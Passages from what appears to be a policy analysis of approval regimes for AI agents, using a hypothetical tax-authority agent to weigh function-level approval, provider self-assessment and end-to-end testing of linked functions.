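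Suppose the tax authority's agent also answers taxpayers' letters, which accounts for €3 million of its €5 million benefit. If all the serious harm comes from freezing accounts, only that function needs approval. The authority pays €600,000 for the approval and €50,000 for self-assessment of the rest. A wrongful refusal also costs less, since the agent can keep answering letters. The total is about €2.1 million, compared with €2.3 million for approving the whole agent. The authority must be able to switch off the freezing function completely, because otherwise a refusal would still block the whole agent.

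Under this split, providers would try to describe their duties as countable to avoid outside review, for instance by treating a limit on the number of calls as if it were the whole ban on harassment. The legislature or regulator should therefore assign each duty to a route. Some duties belong to more than one route. A message can state the correct amount and still mislead the borrower about what will happen if she doesn't pay, so the outside reviewer should read it even after the provider has checked the figure.

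Some faults appear only when two functions work together. Suppose the tax agent's letter-answering function mistakenly records that a taxpayer has ignored a final warning. The account-freezing function then correctly follows its own rules and freezes her account. The provider, when checking the letter-answering function, might treat the mistake as a small clerical error, while an approving body that examined only the freezing function would find nothing wrong. The approving body should therefore test the whole path from incoming letter to frozen account, including any step that the provider has assessed itself.
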